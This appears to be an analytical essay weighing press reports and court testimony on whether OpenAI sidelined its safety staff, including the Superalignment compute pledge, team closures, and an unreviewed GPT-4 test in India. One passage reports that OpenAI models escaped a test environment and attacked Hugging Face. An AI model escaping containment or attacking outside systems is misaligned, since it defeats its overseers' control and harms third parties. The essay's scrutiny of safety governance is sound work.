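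Altman announced the opposite policy on X in October 2025, writing that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had not warned his employees and that the post caused frustration inside the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on mental health and technology, whose role, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), was to advise the company and help define healthy interactions with AI.

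Of the launches described here, this one comes closest to safety staff not being told. But the report is about employees in general, and the people responsible for safety may have known. Altman was also announcing a plan, so staff had months to object before anything was released. He may have been careless. In a follow-up post that TechSpot reproduced, he wrote that he had meant erotica as one example of more freedom for adults and had not expected it to attract so much attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, described his tone towards critics as defiant.

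The Journal reported that employees had objected, warning of compulsive use, a drift towards ever more extreme material, and chatbots replacing real relationships. OpenAI planned to keep children out by using software to estimate each user's age, but the software had at times misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. OpenAI had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let in millions of them.

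The council, made up of outside advisers rather than employees, had less chance to influence the plan. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would ask the members how erotica might affect users' well-being. When it briefed them in January 2026, they unanimously opposed the feature, and one warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". By then OpenAI had told them that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

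That same month OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed the adult mode. According to The Currency, which carried part of the Journal's report, the dismissal followed a leave of absence. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination, and she denied the allegation. The company also said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

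Nothing published so far settles whether OpenAI or Beiermeister is right. The company gave a reason unrelated to her views, and the timing could be a coincidence, given how many people at OpenAI were arguing about the adult mode that winter. But personnel files are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the allegation or her denial. Her case also does little to show that she was left out of the decision, since she knew about the plan and said what she thought of it. If her dismissal was connected with her opposition, it would be retaliation, which is a separate and more serious charge than being overruled.

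OpenAI postponed the adult mode in early March 2026, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers who trained models on sexual material had found that the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. It adds that some employees had doubted that the feature had anything to do with OpenAI's mission. Two people familiar with the matter said investors had asked why the company would risk its reputation for so little gain.

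The Next Web thought the investors' objection might have been decisive. If so, the staff and advisers who opposed the adult mode may have had little influence on the decision, even though they got the result they wanted. OpenAI said it would first carry out long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which were roughly its advisers' concerns. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT continued to restrict requests for erotica.

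## Press reports on computing power, closed teams and partnerships

Leike's complaint in May 2024 that his team sometimes struggled for compute was unusual because it could be compared with a public promise. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the new team and promised a fifth of the company's compute to its work. Reporters have since roughly estimated how much the team received. But the promise can be read in several ways, and OpenAI may have kept it under some of them.

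### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI states the promise twice in the announcement. In the opening, it says it is starting a team, aims to solve the problem within four years and is dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Further down, it repeats the figure, adds the words "over the next four years" and says the compute is for solving the alignment of superintelligence.

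"Secured to date" seems to fix the base at what OpenAI had in July 2023, so a fifth of it becomes a smaller share of the company's computing power with every new data centre. The meaning of "over the next four years" is less clear. OpenAI might have been setting aside a fifth of its 2023 chips for the whole period, or promising a fixed amount of computing to be used up by 2027. "Secured" is also vague, since it could include chips that a company has ordered but not yet received.

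It is also unclear who was to receive the compute. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but it promised the compute to the alignment problem and expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore count compute used for alignment research elsewhere in the company toward the promise. There was also some reason to save most of the compute for later, because the team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good as a person at this work, and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

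Most people who read the announcement in 2023 probably thought the new team would soon have a fifth of OpenAI's chips. The page was also a recruiting notice, and that prospect would have appealed to applicants. Sutskever and Leike were its two listed authors, and Leike later complained that the team was short of computing power.

### What the team received

Four days after Leike's thread, Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that the company had never fulfilled the pledge. Kahn relied on six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both.

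The sources said OpenAI set a compute budget for each team and reassessed it every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, which was extra capacity for new projects. They said Superalignment's regular budget was far below a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

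The team still did some of its research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising superintelligence. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

This account is more useful than Leike's thread because it names a procedure and the executives who ran it. It also shows that the team had a regular way to ask for chips and got an answer. It does not compare the team with others. If OpenAI was also refusing most flex requests from the people who trained its products, the refusals would suggest a general shortage, although that would not excuse the company from a specific promise.

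The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman and then stopped working at the company. They thought he was the only person on the team with enough political standing to win arguments about its compute. One source said the problems had been there from the beginning. Both accounts may be right, since an existing shortage of chips could have worsened after the crisis. The date matters for judging motive, because a shortage that began in the summer of 2023 cannot have been a consequence of Sutskever's vote.

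Four people told the New Yorker, for its April 2026 investigation of Altman and OpenAI, that the team's actual share of computing power had been one to two per cent. A researcher said that most of it was on the company's oldest chips. Tech Brew repeated both points in its summary of the investigation. According to the New Yorker, Murati told Leike that the pledge had never been realistic. OpenAI denied the magazine's account.

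Some of the New Yorker's four sources may also have spoken to Fortune, so the two reports may draw on fewer than ten people. About 25 people remained on the team when it closed, and a handful of them could have supplied much of what both publications printed. Still, the two reports agree with each other and with Leike, who spoke under his own name, so the team almost certainly received much less than a fifth.

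### How one or two per cent could fit the pledge

The following figures are invented to show how much the interpretation matters. Suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had enough chips to do 100 units of computing a year, and later had three times as many chips.

| Reading of the pledge | Units owed each year | Share of the 2023 base | Share of a fleet three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, available at once and for all four years | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
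| A fixed stock of 20 units, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| The same stock, with most of it saved for the fourth year | 1 to 2 in each of the first three years | 1% to 2% | 0.3% to 0.7% |

On the first reading, a team with two per cent of OpenAI's computing power received far less than it was owed, even if the fleet had tripled. On the second, two per cent of the larger fleet would be 6 units a year, slightly more than the company owed, while one per cent would be 3 units, which is too little. On the third, the team had no grounds for complaint yet.

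One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20 per cent, and listed three possibilities: a fifth in each of the four years, five per cent a year, or one or two per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The last possibility almost exactly matches the share that the New Yorker reported.

However, on the even-spread reading, OpenAI kept its promise only if its computing power grew very quickly. The team existed for only ten months, and if OpenAI's computing power had doubled in that time, an even share would have been 2.5 per cent, more than the team is said to have received. The third reading depends on a large allocation in the fourth year, when the team no longer existed. OpenAI could still have kept that version of the promise by giving the compute to alignment researchers in other teams.

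The detail about the oldest chips is also ambiguous. Old chips do less work per hour, so two per cent of the machines might have provided well under two per cent of the computing power. But the company had promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so it could have kept its word literally by handing over chips from that period, which were no longer new by the spring of 2024.

Murati's reported remark is the best evidence against the generous readings. If OpenAI's leaders had understood the pledge as a small, fixed amount that they were already supplying, she would have had no reason to call it unrealistic. Her remark implies that she, the company's chief technology officer, thought the pledge was much larger than what the team was getting. But the remark is a second-hand account of a private conversation, and OpenAI disputes the report it comes from.

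To settle most of this, outsiders would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, including chips on order, and how much it had in each quarter afterwards. They would also need the team's quarterly budgets and actual use, adjusted for the age of the chips, and a list of any other projects the company counted towards the pledge. An internal plan from 2023 showing the intended allocation for each year would be better still, because it would show what OpenAI meant at the time.

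This is a denial of resources, the best supported of the four forms of exclusion. The company may also have broken a promise, though this is less certain than Fortune's headline suggests. Its side is still hard to defend without that plan.

### How four teams ended

OpenAI has closed or broken up at least three teams whose work touched on safety, and a fourth case is in dispute.

| Team | Began | Ended | Where the staff went |
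|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Before October 2024 | October 2024 | The chief economist and other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | Other teams |
| Preparedness | Late 2023 | July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Specialist leads under the head of safety |

According to Kahn, OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them after Leike had announced his resignation on a Friday. Fortune (2024) noted that Bloomberg reported the closure that same day, so the members can have known only shortly before the public did. The team had lost both of its leaders within a week, and OpenAI may have seen little point in keeping it without them.

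The AGI Readiness team closed when Brundage left, and the public learned of it from his announcement. He therefore knew in advance, but the published accounts don't establish when his colleagues found out. Campbell later testified about the closure.

In September 2024, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, on the same day that Murati said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams "in recent weeks" and made Achiam its chief futurist. The employees therefore knew about their moves before the press reported them.

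Accounts differ on what OpenAI's mission alignment team did. In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, published in TechCrunch, Ropek (2026) described its purpose as ensuring that AI systems were safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Ftrain quoted a different version of the story, which gave the purpose as communicating the company's mission to the public and to employees. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the team "a support function" that helped staff and the public understand the mission and the effects of AI.

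If OpenAI's description is right, most of the seven were not safety staff in the sense used here, because their job was to explain the company's purpose rather than test or control its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, which seems mistaken. Superalignment had more than three times as many people, a technical research programme and a claim on a large amount of compute. The closure of Mission Alignment is weak evidence that OpenAI was cutting back on safety research, even though its name sounds like that of a safety research team.

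The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is partly about what counts as a team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its first report and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer ran the team. The Next Web added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

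Both sides therefore agree that different people are responsible for different dangers, but not on whether those people still form a team. The practical question is whether anyone below Jain now looks at all the catastrophic risks together, as Scandinaro did for about five months. OpenAI's statement did not name a successor. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

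The change came weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In early August, the company slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking ability. The Safety Advisory Group was responsible for judging when a model reached a critical threshold. The Preparedness team could influence that judgement by supplying evidence, but The Next Web overstated the team's power when it argued that a named team had previously owned the decision.

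### The case for spreading safety staff across research

In its defence, OpenAI says safety researchers have more effect when they work alongside the people who build the models. In July 2026, shortly before the Preparedness dispute, the company put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. The Next Web reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff this would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to Calcalist, Brockman said in August that the restructuring would integrate research, safety and security more deeply with model development.

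People outside the company had made the same argument two years earlier. After OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating it from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". A central team's warnings can also be forgotten, since the engineers who could fix a problem may never read its reports.

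The hurried testing of GPT-4o in 2024 gives this argument some support, because the preparedness team received the model late. Testers inside the group that trained the model would probably have seen earlier versions and started sooner. Chen's promise of an earlier role is meant to address this problem, and if OpenAI keeps it, fewer safety staff will probably be told too late.

But putting research and safety under one executive also makes it easier to overrule safety researchers without anyone else noticing. A disagreement between the two groups can go no further than that executive, much as the objections to Google's Bard went no further than the reviewers' own manager. Critics of the July merger said that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. The Information wrote that the 2024 restructuring appeared to concentrate more power directly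 under Altman.

Splitting up a team also makes a promise about resources nearly impossible to check. While Superalignment existed, its members could compare their budget with the pledge and complain. Once they had joined other teams, OpenAI could describe almost any research on controlling its models as part of the fifth it had promised, and no single group would know the total. The researchers might well have received more compute after the move, but nobody outside the company can tell.

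Repeated reorganisation causes problems, whichever structure is better. A researcher who has had three managers in a year may struggle to get a warning heard, even if nobody wants to ignore it. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the July merger, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left the same month. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Achiam had also left by mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation. The Financial Times reported that the reshuffles frustrated staff.

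An exchange in the New Yorker's investigation suggests how far OpenAI had moved from the language it used in 2023. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, or preventing human extinction, a company representative seemed confused and answered, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. Altman told the magazine that his outlook did not match much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". OpenAI had safety staff studying loss of control that same year, so the representative's remark is good evidence only of how the company talks about this work, not of whether anyone there does it.

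### Microsoft's veto and the Pentagon agreement

The clearest report of a safety leader learning too late about a partnership concerns events in 2019, when Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI and the company was negotiating a large investment from Microsoft. Amodei kept more than 200 pages of notes during his time there, and the New Yorker drew on them in 2026. The notes describe his support for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, which said that if another company came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing and give its resources to that company.

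Tech Brew reports that preserving this clause was Amodei's top safety demand in the negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had gained the power to veto any such merger. The promise would still have been in the charter, but OpenAI could no longer keep it without Microsoft's permission.

Amodei's complaint is much more specific than those in most resignation statements. It identifies the decision, the term that mattered and roughly when the person responsible for safety found out. Notes from the time are also better evidence than memories, which people can unintentionally change after falling out with a former employer. But Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, and his notes give his side. A dated draft of the contract would show whether he missed an earlier chance to see the veto.

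Kokotajlo also claimed that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without going through a joint review, so OpenAI's own leaders may not have known about the test beforehand either. A partnership can leave safety staff out of a decision even when their employer doesn't want to exclude them.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 is less informative about safety staff. Kalinowski, who resigned over it, was not on the safety staff, and her complaint about the missing guardrails doesn't show when she learned of the negotiations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* mentions that employees raised concerns after the company entered this work. If they first spoke up after the announcement, they were too late to influence whether OpenAI signed, but perhaps not too late to influence the terms that followed. Military negotiations are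 also kept confidential for reasons unrelated to safety staff, and most product staff probably knew no more about them than safety staff did.

### Working with outside evaluators

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, raised a different issue about outside organisations. They addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and another advisory council. All three had worked on safety. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also took part in the investigation. Wang had helped to lead the company's work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or release.

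They responded to the charge of mishandling sensitive information by saying that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that the company had encouraged them to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations. They denied being the source of a leak to The Information. They wrote that everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal one month could lead to dismissal the next.

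Outsiders cannot judge the dismissals without knowing what information the three shared and with whom. A company has good reason to control what confidential information gets out, particularly when its models can find ways to attack computer systems. But evaluators such as METR depend on employees to explain how a model was trained and what went wrong with it. If staff become afraid to talk to them, the evaluators will have less information, and so will anyone trying to corroborate a later complaint.

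Korbak and colleagues also wrote in the letter, in OpenAI's favour, that until the week of their dismissal they could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They had just lost their jobs and had little reason to flatter the company, so this is fairly strong evidence that at least some safety staff could still argue with it in 2026, though it does not show how often they won.

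## Court testimony and internal records

In April and May 2026, former OpenAI staff and directors testified in federal court in Oakland, California, about how the company had handled its safety reviews. They were witnesses in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. The case also made public text messages and internal documents written before anyone was preparing for a trial.

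### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit and left in 2018. He sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of shifting OpenAI toward making money behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages and for OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company to be reversed. Altman replied that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

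Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had promised to put safety before profit, and that a skipped review was therefore a sign that it had abandoned its mission. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said (Fortune, 2026). Witnesses could testify about whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures, but the court did not try to establish how dangerous any model was.

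Musk had a commercial interest in the result. He founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX, which he heads, acquired it early in 2026. OpenAI (2025) alleged in a court filing that he had quit after Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused to give him control of the company or let Tesla absorb it. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt suggested that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk also admitted he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them.

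The two sides' legal strategies affected whom the jury heard, though this doesn't make the former employees' evidence false. On 7 May, Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, the former AGI Readiness researcher. They then presented a recorded deposition (questioning under oath before the trial) by Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, and called David Schizer, a law professor they were paying $1,500 an hour. They had good reason to choose people with complaints rather than look for a safety researcher who thought the reviews worked well. OpenAI's lawyers could have looked for one, but according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), they argued mainly that Musk had known about the for-profit plans, had supported them and had sued too late. They could win on that argument without defending the safety process.

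On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had missed the legal deadline. Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public (2026)). Musk said he would appeal. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors never had to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations as a charity. They also made no finding about Altman's honesty or any safety review, so OpenAI cannot cite the verdict as proof that its reviews were adequate.

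### Rosie Campbell's evidence

According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell testified that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021, that people there often talked about AGI and safety, and that it later became more focused on products. She was concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return in 2023 lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. When OpenAI closed her team, about half the team left instead of taking other jobs at the company, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

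Campbell's most specific complaint was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

OpenAI's lawyers also got her to say that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This helped OpenAI against Musk, who had presented himself as the defender of its safety mission. It does little to rebut her complaint, because a company can be more careful than xAI and still skip a review. It does make her a more credible witness, because her answer hurt the side that had called her.

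Campbell agreed that OpenAI probably needed a lot of money to build AGI. When the lawyers asked about the computing power OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft, she said commercial products needed it but it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. The two answers are compatible if the mission is to make AGI benefit humanity, which someone other than OpenAI might achieve.

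The jury also heard that Campbell had signed the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return. She said she had feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her explanation suggests that some of the 700 or so people who signed may not have been endorsing Altman, although she gave it after leaving the company and while testifying for his opponent.

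OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, five months before it closed Campbell's team, AGI Readiness. Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony wrongly says she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both teams. TechCrunch says only that the two closures happened in the same period, which is correct but imprecise. It makes a small error in putting Campbell on the AGI Readiness team from 2021, since she joined OpenAI to work on policies for outside developers.

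The official transcript would show whether Campbell or the reporter merged the two closures. The reporter seems more likely to have done so, because anyone who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI in May 2024 would remember the month when Sutskever and Leike left. The error could lead readers to conclude that OpenAI closed both of its long-term safety teams at once, which would look more like a purge. The Mendocino Voice (2026) carried the same Bay City News report as Piedmont Exedra, so the two articles count as a single source for the claim.

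### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft was testing chatbots in India before the disputed test. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there "based on earlier models" in late 2020, before it and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board. On 23 November 2022 a user complained publicly about a chatbot called Sydney. Fortune (2023) found the complaint three months later, when Sydney had become notorious for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. The complaint is good evidence that users in India were talking to the chatbot by that date, but those users could not have known which model it ran on.

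Altman briefed OpenAI's directors for many hours at a December 2022 meeting but did not mention India. As McCauley, one of the directors, was leaving, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" there. Microsoft had released a model in India without completing the required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, later said that it was "kind of completely ignored" (also quoted by Madhyamam Online).

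The public first heard of the missing review in June 2024, when Kokotajlo described it to The New York Times. He said that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft was testing a version of Bing that contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that colleagues had told him Microsoft did not have the Deployment Safety Board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

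In the version of the Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied Kokotajlo's claim. He said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Microsoft then acknowledged that Kokotajlo was right.

Later reports disagree about when Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4. Madhyamam Online says it did so only after the New Yorker published its investigation of Altman in April 2026. But a copy of the Times article posted on The Lowdown Blog in June 2024 says that Shaw "initially denied" the claims. The Times would not have written "initially" if Microsoft had still been denying them, so Microsoft reversed itself in June 2024, soon after the article came out and almost two years before the New Yorker retold the story. Madhyamam Online probably mistook an old admission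 for a response to the new investigation.

Shaw may have lied, or he may have asked people at Microsoft who knew only about the older tests. The second explanation has some support, because people at Microsoft had been wrong about the company's tests before. In February 2023, a Microsoft manager wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without a single complaint, and he later acknowledged that his team had missed some. Shaw's flat denial in June 2024 still gave outsiders good reason to doubt Kokotajlo, although Kokotajlo was right.

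Microsoft's admission is the strongest evidence because the company had denied the claim and gained nothing by conceding it. The accounts from Kokotajlo, McCauley and Campbell may not be independent, since a few people at OpenAI could have been the original source for all three. Kokotajlo heard about the missing approval from colleagues, and McCauley heard about the test from an employee. Court reports don't explain how Campbell knew. Microsoft's 2023 statement that GPT-4 had gone through the joint board's review may be true of the public release that March, but it left out the earlier test.

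It is less clear what OpenAI's leaders knew. Madhyamam Online reports both that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test and that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Both can be true only if less senior staff gave the advice without telling the leadership. If Altman did not know either, his silence at the December meeting was not concealment. But at least one employee knew by the end of that meeting, and the complaint about Sydney was already public. A dated message to or from Altman about India would help settle the question.

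The India test is the best-documented case in this history of safety reviewers not being told. However, Microsoft was the company that failed to tell them, and some of its own members on the board, which included people from both companies, may have known. Kokotajlo also charged that the board did nothing once it found out. That is a criticism of the reviewers themselves, and it has much less support because Microsoft's reversal did not concern the board's later conduct.

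It is also hard to say what a review would have found in 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert and another former director, said in her deposition that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's live notes (2026). If they were still slapdash that autumn, the reviewers might well have approved the model and missed its strange behaviour. Schizer, the law professor, did not think this mattered. He testified that if a safety review is needed, it has to happen whatever its result.

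### What Altman said about approvals

At the same December 2022 meeting, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, which was still three months from release. Toner asked for the documents and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune the model for their own purposes, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. An earlier account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, mentions three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, of which the panel had approved only one. The two accounts are consistent, though both may come from Toner.

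If she is right, the safety panel was doing its job, since it had reviewed the features and withheld approval of two. The complaint is that Altman misinformed the directors about the panel's decisions, and neither account suggests that OpenAI released the two features without permission. Altman may have been careless, or he may have expected the remaining approvals to arrive soon. Either way, directors who believed the panel had already approved the features would have had no reason to ask about its concerns.

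In a 2023 dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, Altman apparently told Murati that the model did not need the safety board's approval, and cited Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel. When Murati asked Kwon over Slack, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative later said the matter was "not a big deal".

Murati described the exchange under oath in a recorded deposition that the jury saw on 6 May. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, Peters (2026) reported that a lawyer asked her whether Altman had told the truth about the legal department's view, and she answered, "No." She said she had checked with Kwon and found that his account differed from Altman's, which she called a "misalignment." She then made sure the model went through the board.

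Kwon's message is good evidence that he had not told Altman the model was exempt, or at least did not remember doing so. He wrote it at the time, and he is still an OpenAI executive, so he had no obvious wish to damage Altman. The message cannot show whether Altman lied or misunderstood an earlier conversation. Murati's "No" is her own judgement on that question, and she now runs a competing AI company.

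Press reports have confused the approval disputes with each other and with the India test, although the three differ in important ways.

| Episode | Date | Allegation | Review by the safety board |
|---|---|---|---|
| India test | Late 2022 | Microsoft released an early GPT-4 without approval | None before the release |
| GPT-4 features | December 2022 | Altman told directors that the panel had approved features it had not | Under way, with one of three features approved |
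| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Altman told Murati that the lawyers saw no need for a review | Took place because Murati made sure of it |

*Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman wrongly described GPT-4 Turbo as exempt from review "before its launch in India". That account conflates Altman's 2023 remark with Microsoft's 2022 test of a different model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* more carefully notes that the New Yorker identified the model in Murati's story as GPT-4 Turbo.

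According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct. Murati had testified the day before that she put the model through the board. Schizer was there to give an opinion on facts that others had to prove, so his answer was proper, but it is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review.

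### Sutskever's memos and Leike's email

Sutskever, who was himself a director, passed Kwon's message to the other directors in the autumn of 2023. He and some colleagues had compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary on Altman and Brockman. Sutskever sent the final memos as disappearing messages so that nobody else would see them. The longest known memo is 52 pages long. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he confirms sending it to the independent directors.

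In his memos, Sutskever wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also alleged that Altman had deceived colleagues about safety procedures. Much of the rest concerns ordinary management, such as offering two people the same job. The memos are valuable for the messages they preserve, but Sutskever chose those messages to persuade directors to act against Altman.

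He also relied heavily on Murati. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, described her as the source of many of his screenshots. The memos and Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo should therefore not count as independent sources. Support for both comes from Kwon's written reply.

In September 2022 Murati wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management, including "constant panic" over projects and goals, so she did not invent her criticism after they fell out. Yet she was the first to sign the letter demanding his return. Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" of the directors after helping to persuade them. Murati said that her criticism was "completely management related", so it may be wrong to call her a safety dissident.

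After GPT-4's release in March 2023, Leike emailed OpenAI board members that the company had been "going off the rails on its mission". He wrote that it put products and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. He also worried that companies like Google were learning from OpenAI to release models faster and ignore safety problems. Google had opened Bard to the public that March, over the objections of its own reviewers.

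The email supports Leike's statement in his 2024 resignation thread that he had disagreed with the leadership "for quite some time". It also shows that he could take his concerns directly to the directors, whom few safety researchers at any company can reach. McCauley wrote to her fellow directors that they should be increasing their scrutiny. Leike complained that OpenAI had the wrong priorities, but in the passages made public he does not identify a decision that anyone had kept from him.

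The directors also complained that they were not kept informed. Toner has said that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and McCauley testified that the directors could not trust the information they received. Safety staff may still have known about the launch, so the board's surprise does not by itself show that the people who tested ChatGPT were bypassed.

### The WilmerHale review

When Altman returned in November 2023, the directors who lost their seats insisted on an outside investigation of their allegations and wanted a new board independent enough to oversee it. Two new directors, Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, joined after close conversations with Altman. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation and produced no written report.

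In a short summary published in March 2024, OpenAI said that Altman's removal resulted from a breakdown of trust between him and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his dismissal. TechCrunch calls the India test one of the red flags that led the board to fire him. The two explanations may be compatible, because the directors could have been less alarmed by the test than by Altman's failure to mention it.

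Without a written report, outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale examined the India test, the features Toner asked about or Kwon's message. They also cannot tell what Altman said if the firm's lawyers raised them. The firm could have compared what he told colleagues with the Deployment Safety Board's records of what it had approved and when. Court coverage relies mostly on people's memories of those approvals three years later.

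## Who speaks and who stays silent

Lawyers chose the witnesses who testified about OpenAI in Oakland, and other people chose to resign in public or speak to reporters. Neither group is a representative sample of safety staff. This hardly matters for some claims, since one reliable witness or document can establish, for example, that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without a review. But the claim that AI companies routinely exclude their safety staff is about a whole workforce, and judging it requires some idea of how many people work on safety and what those who have stayed silent would say.

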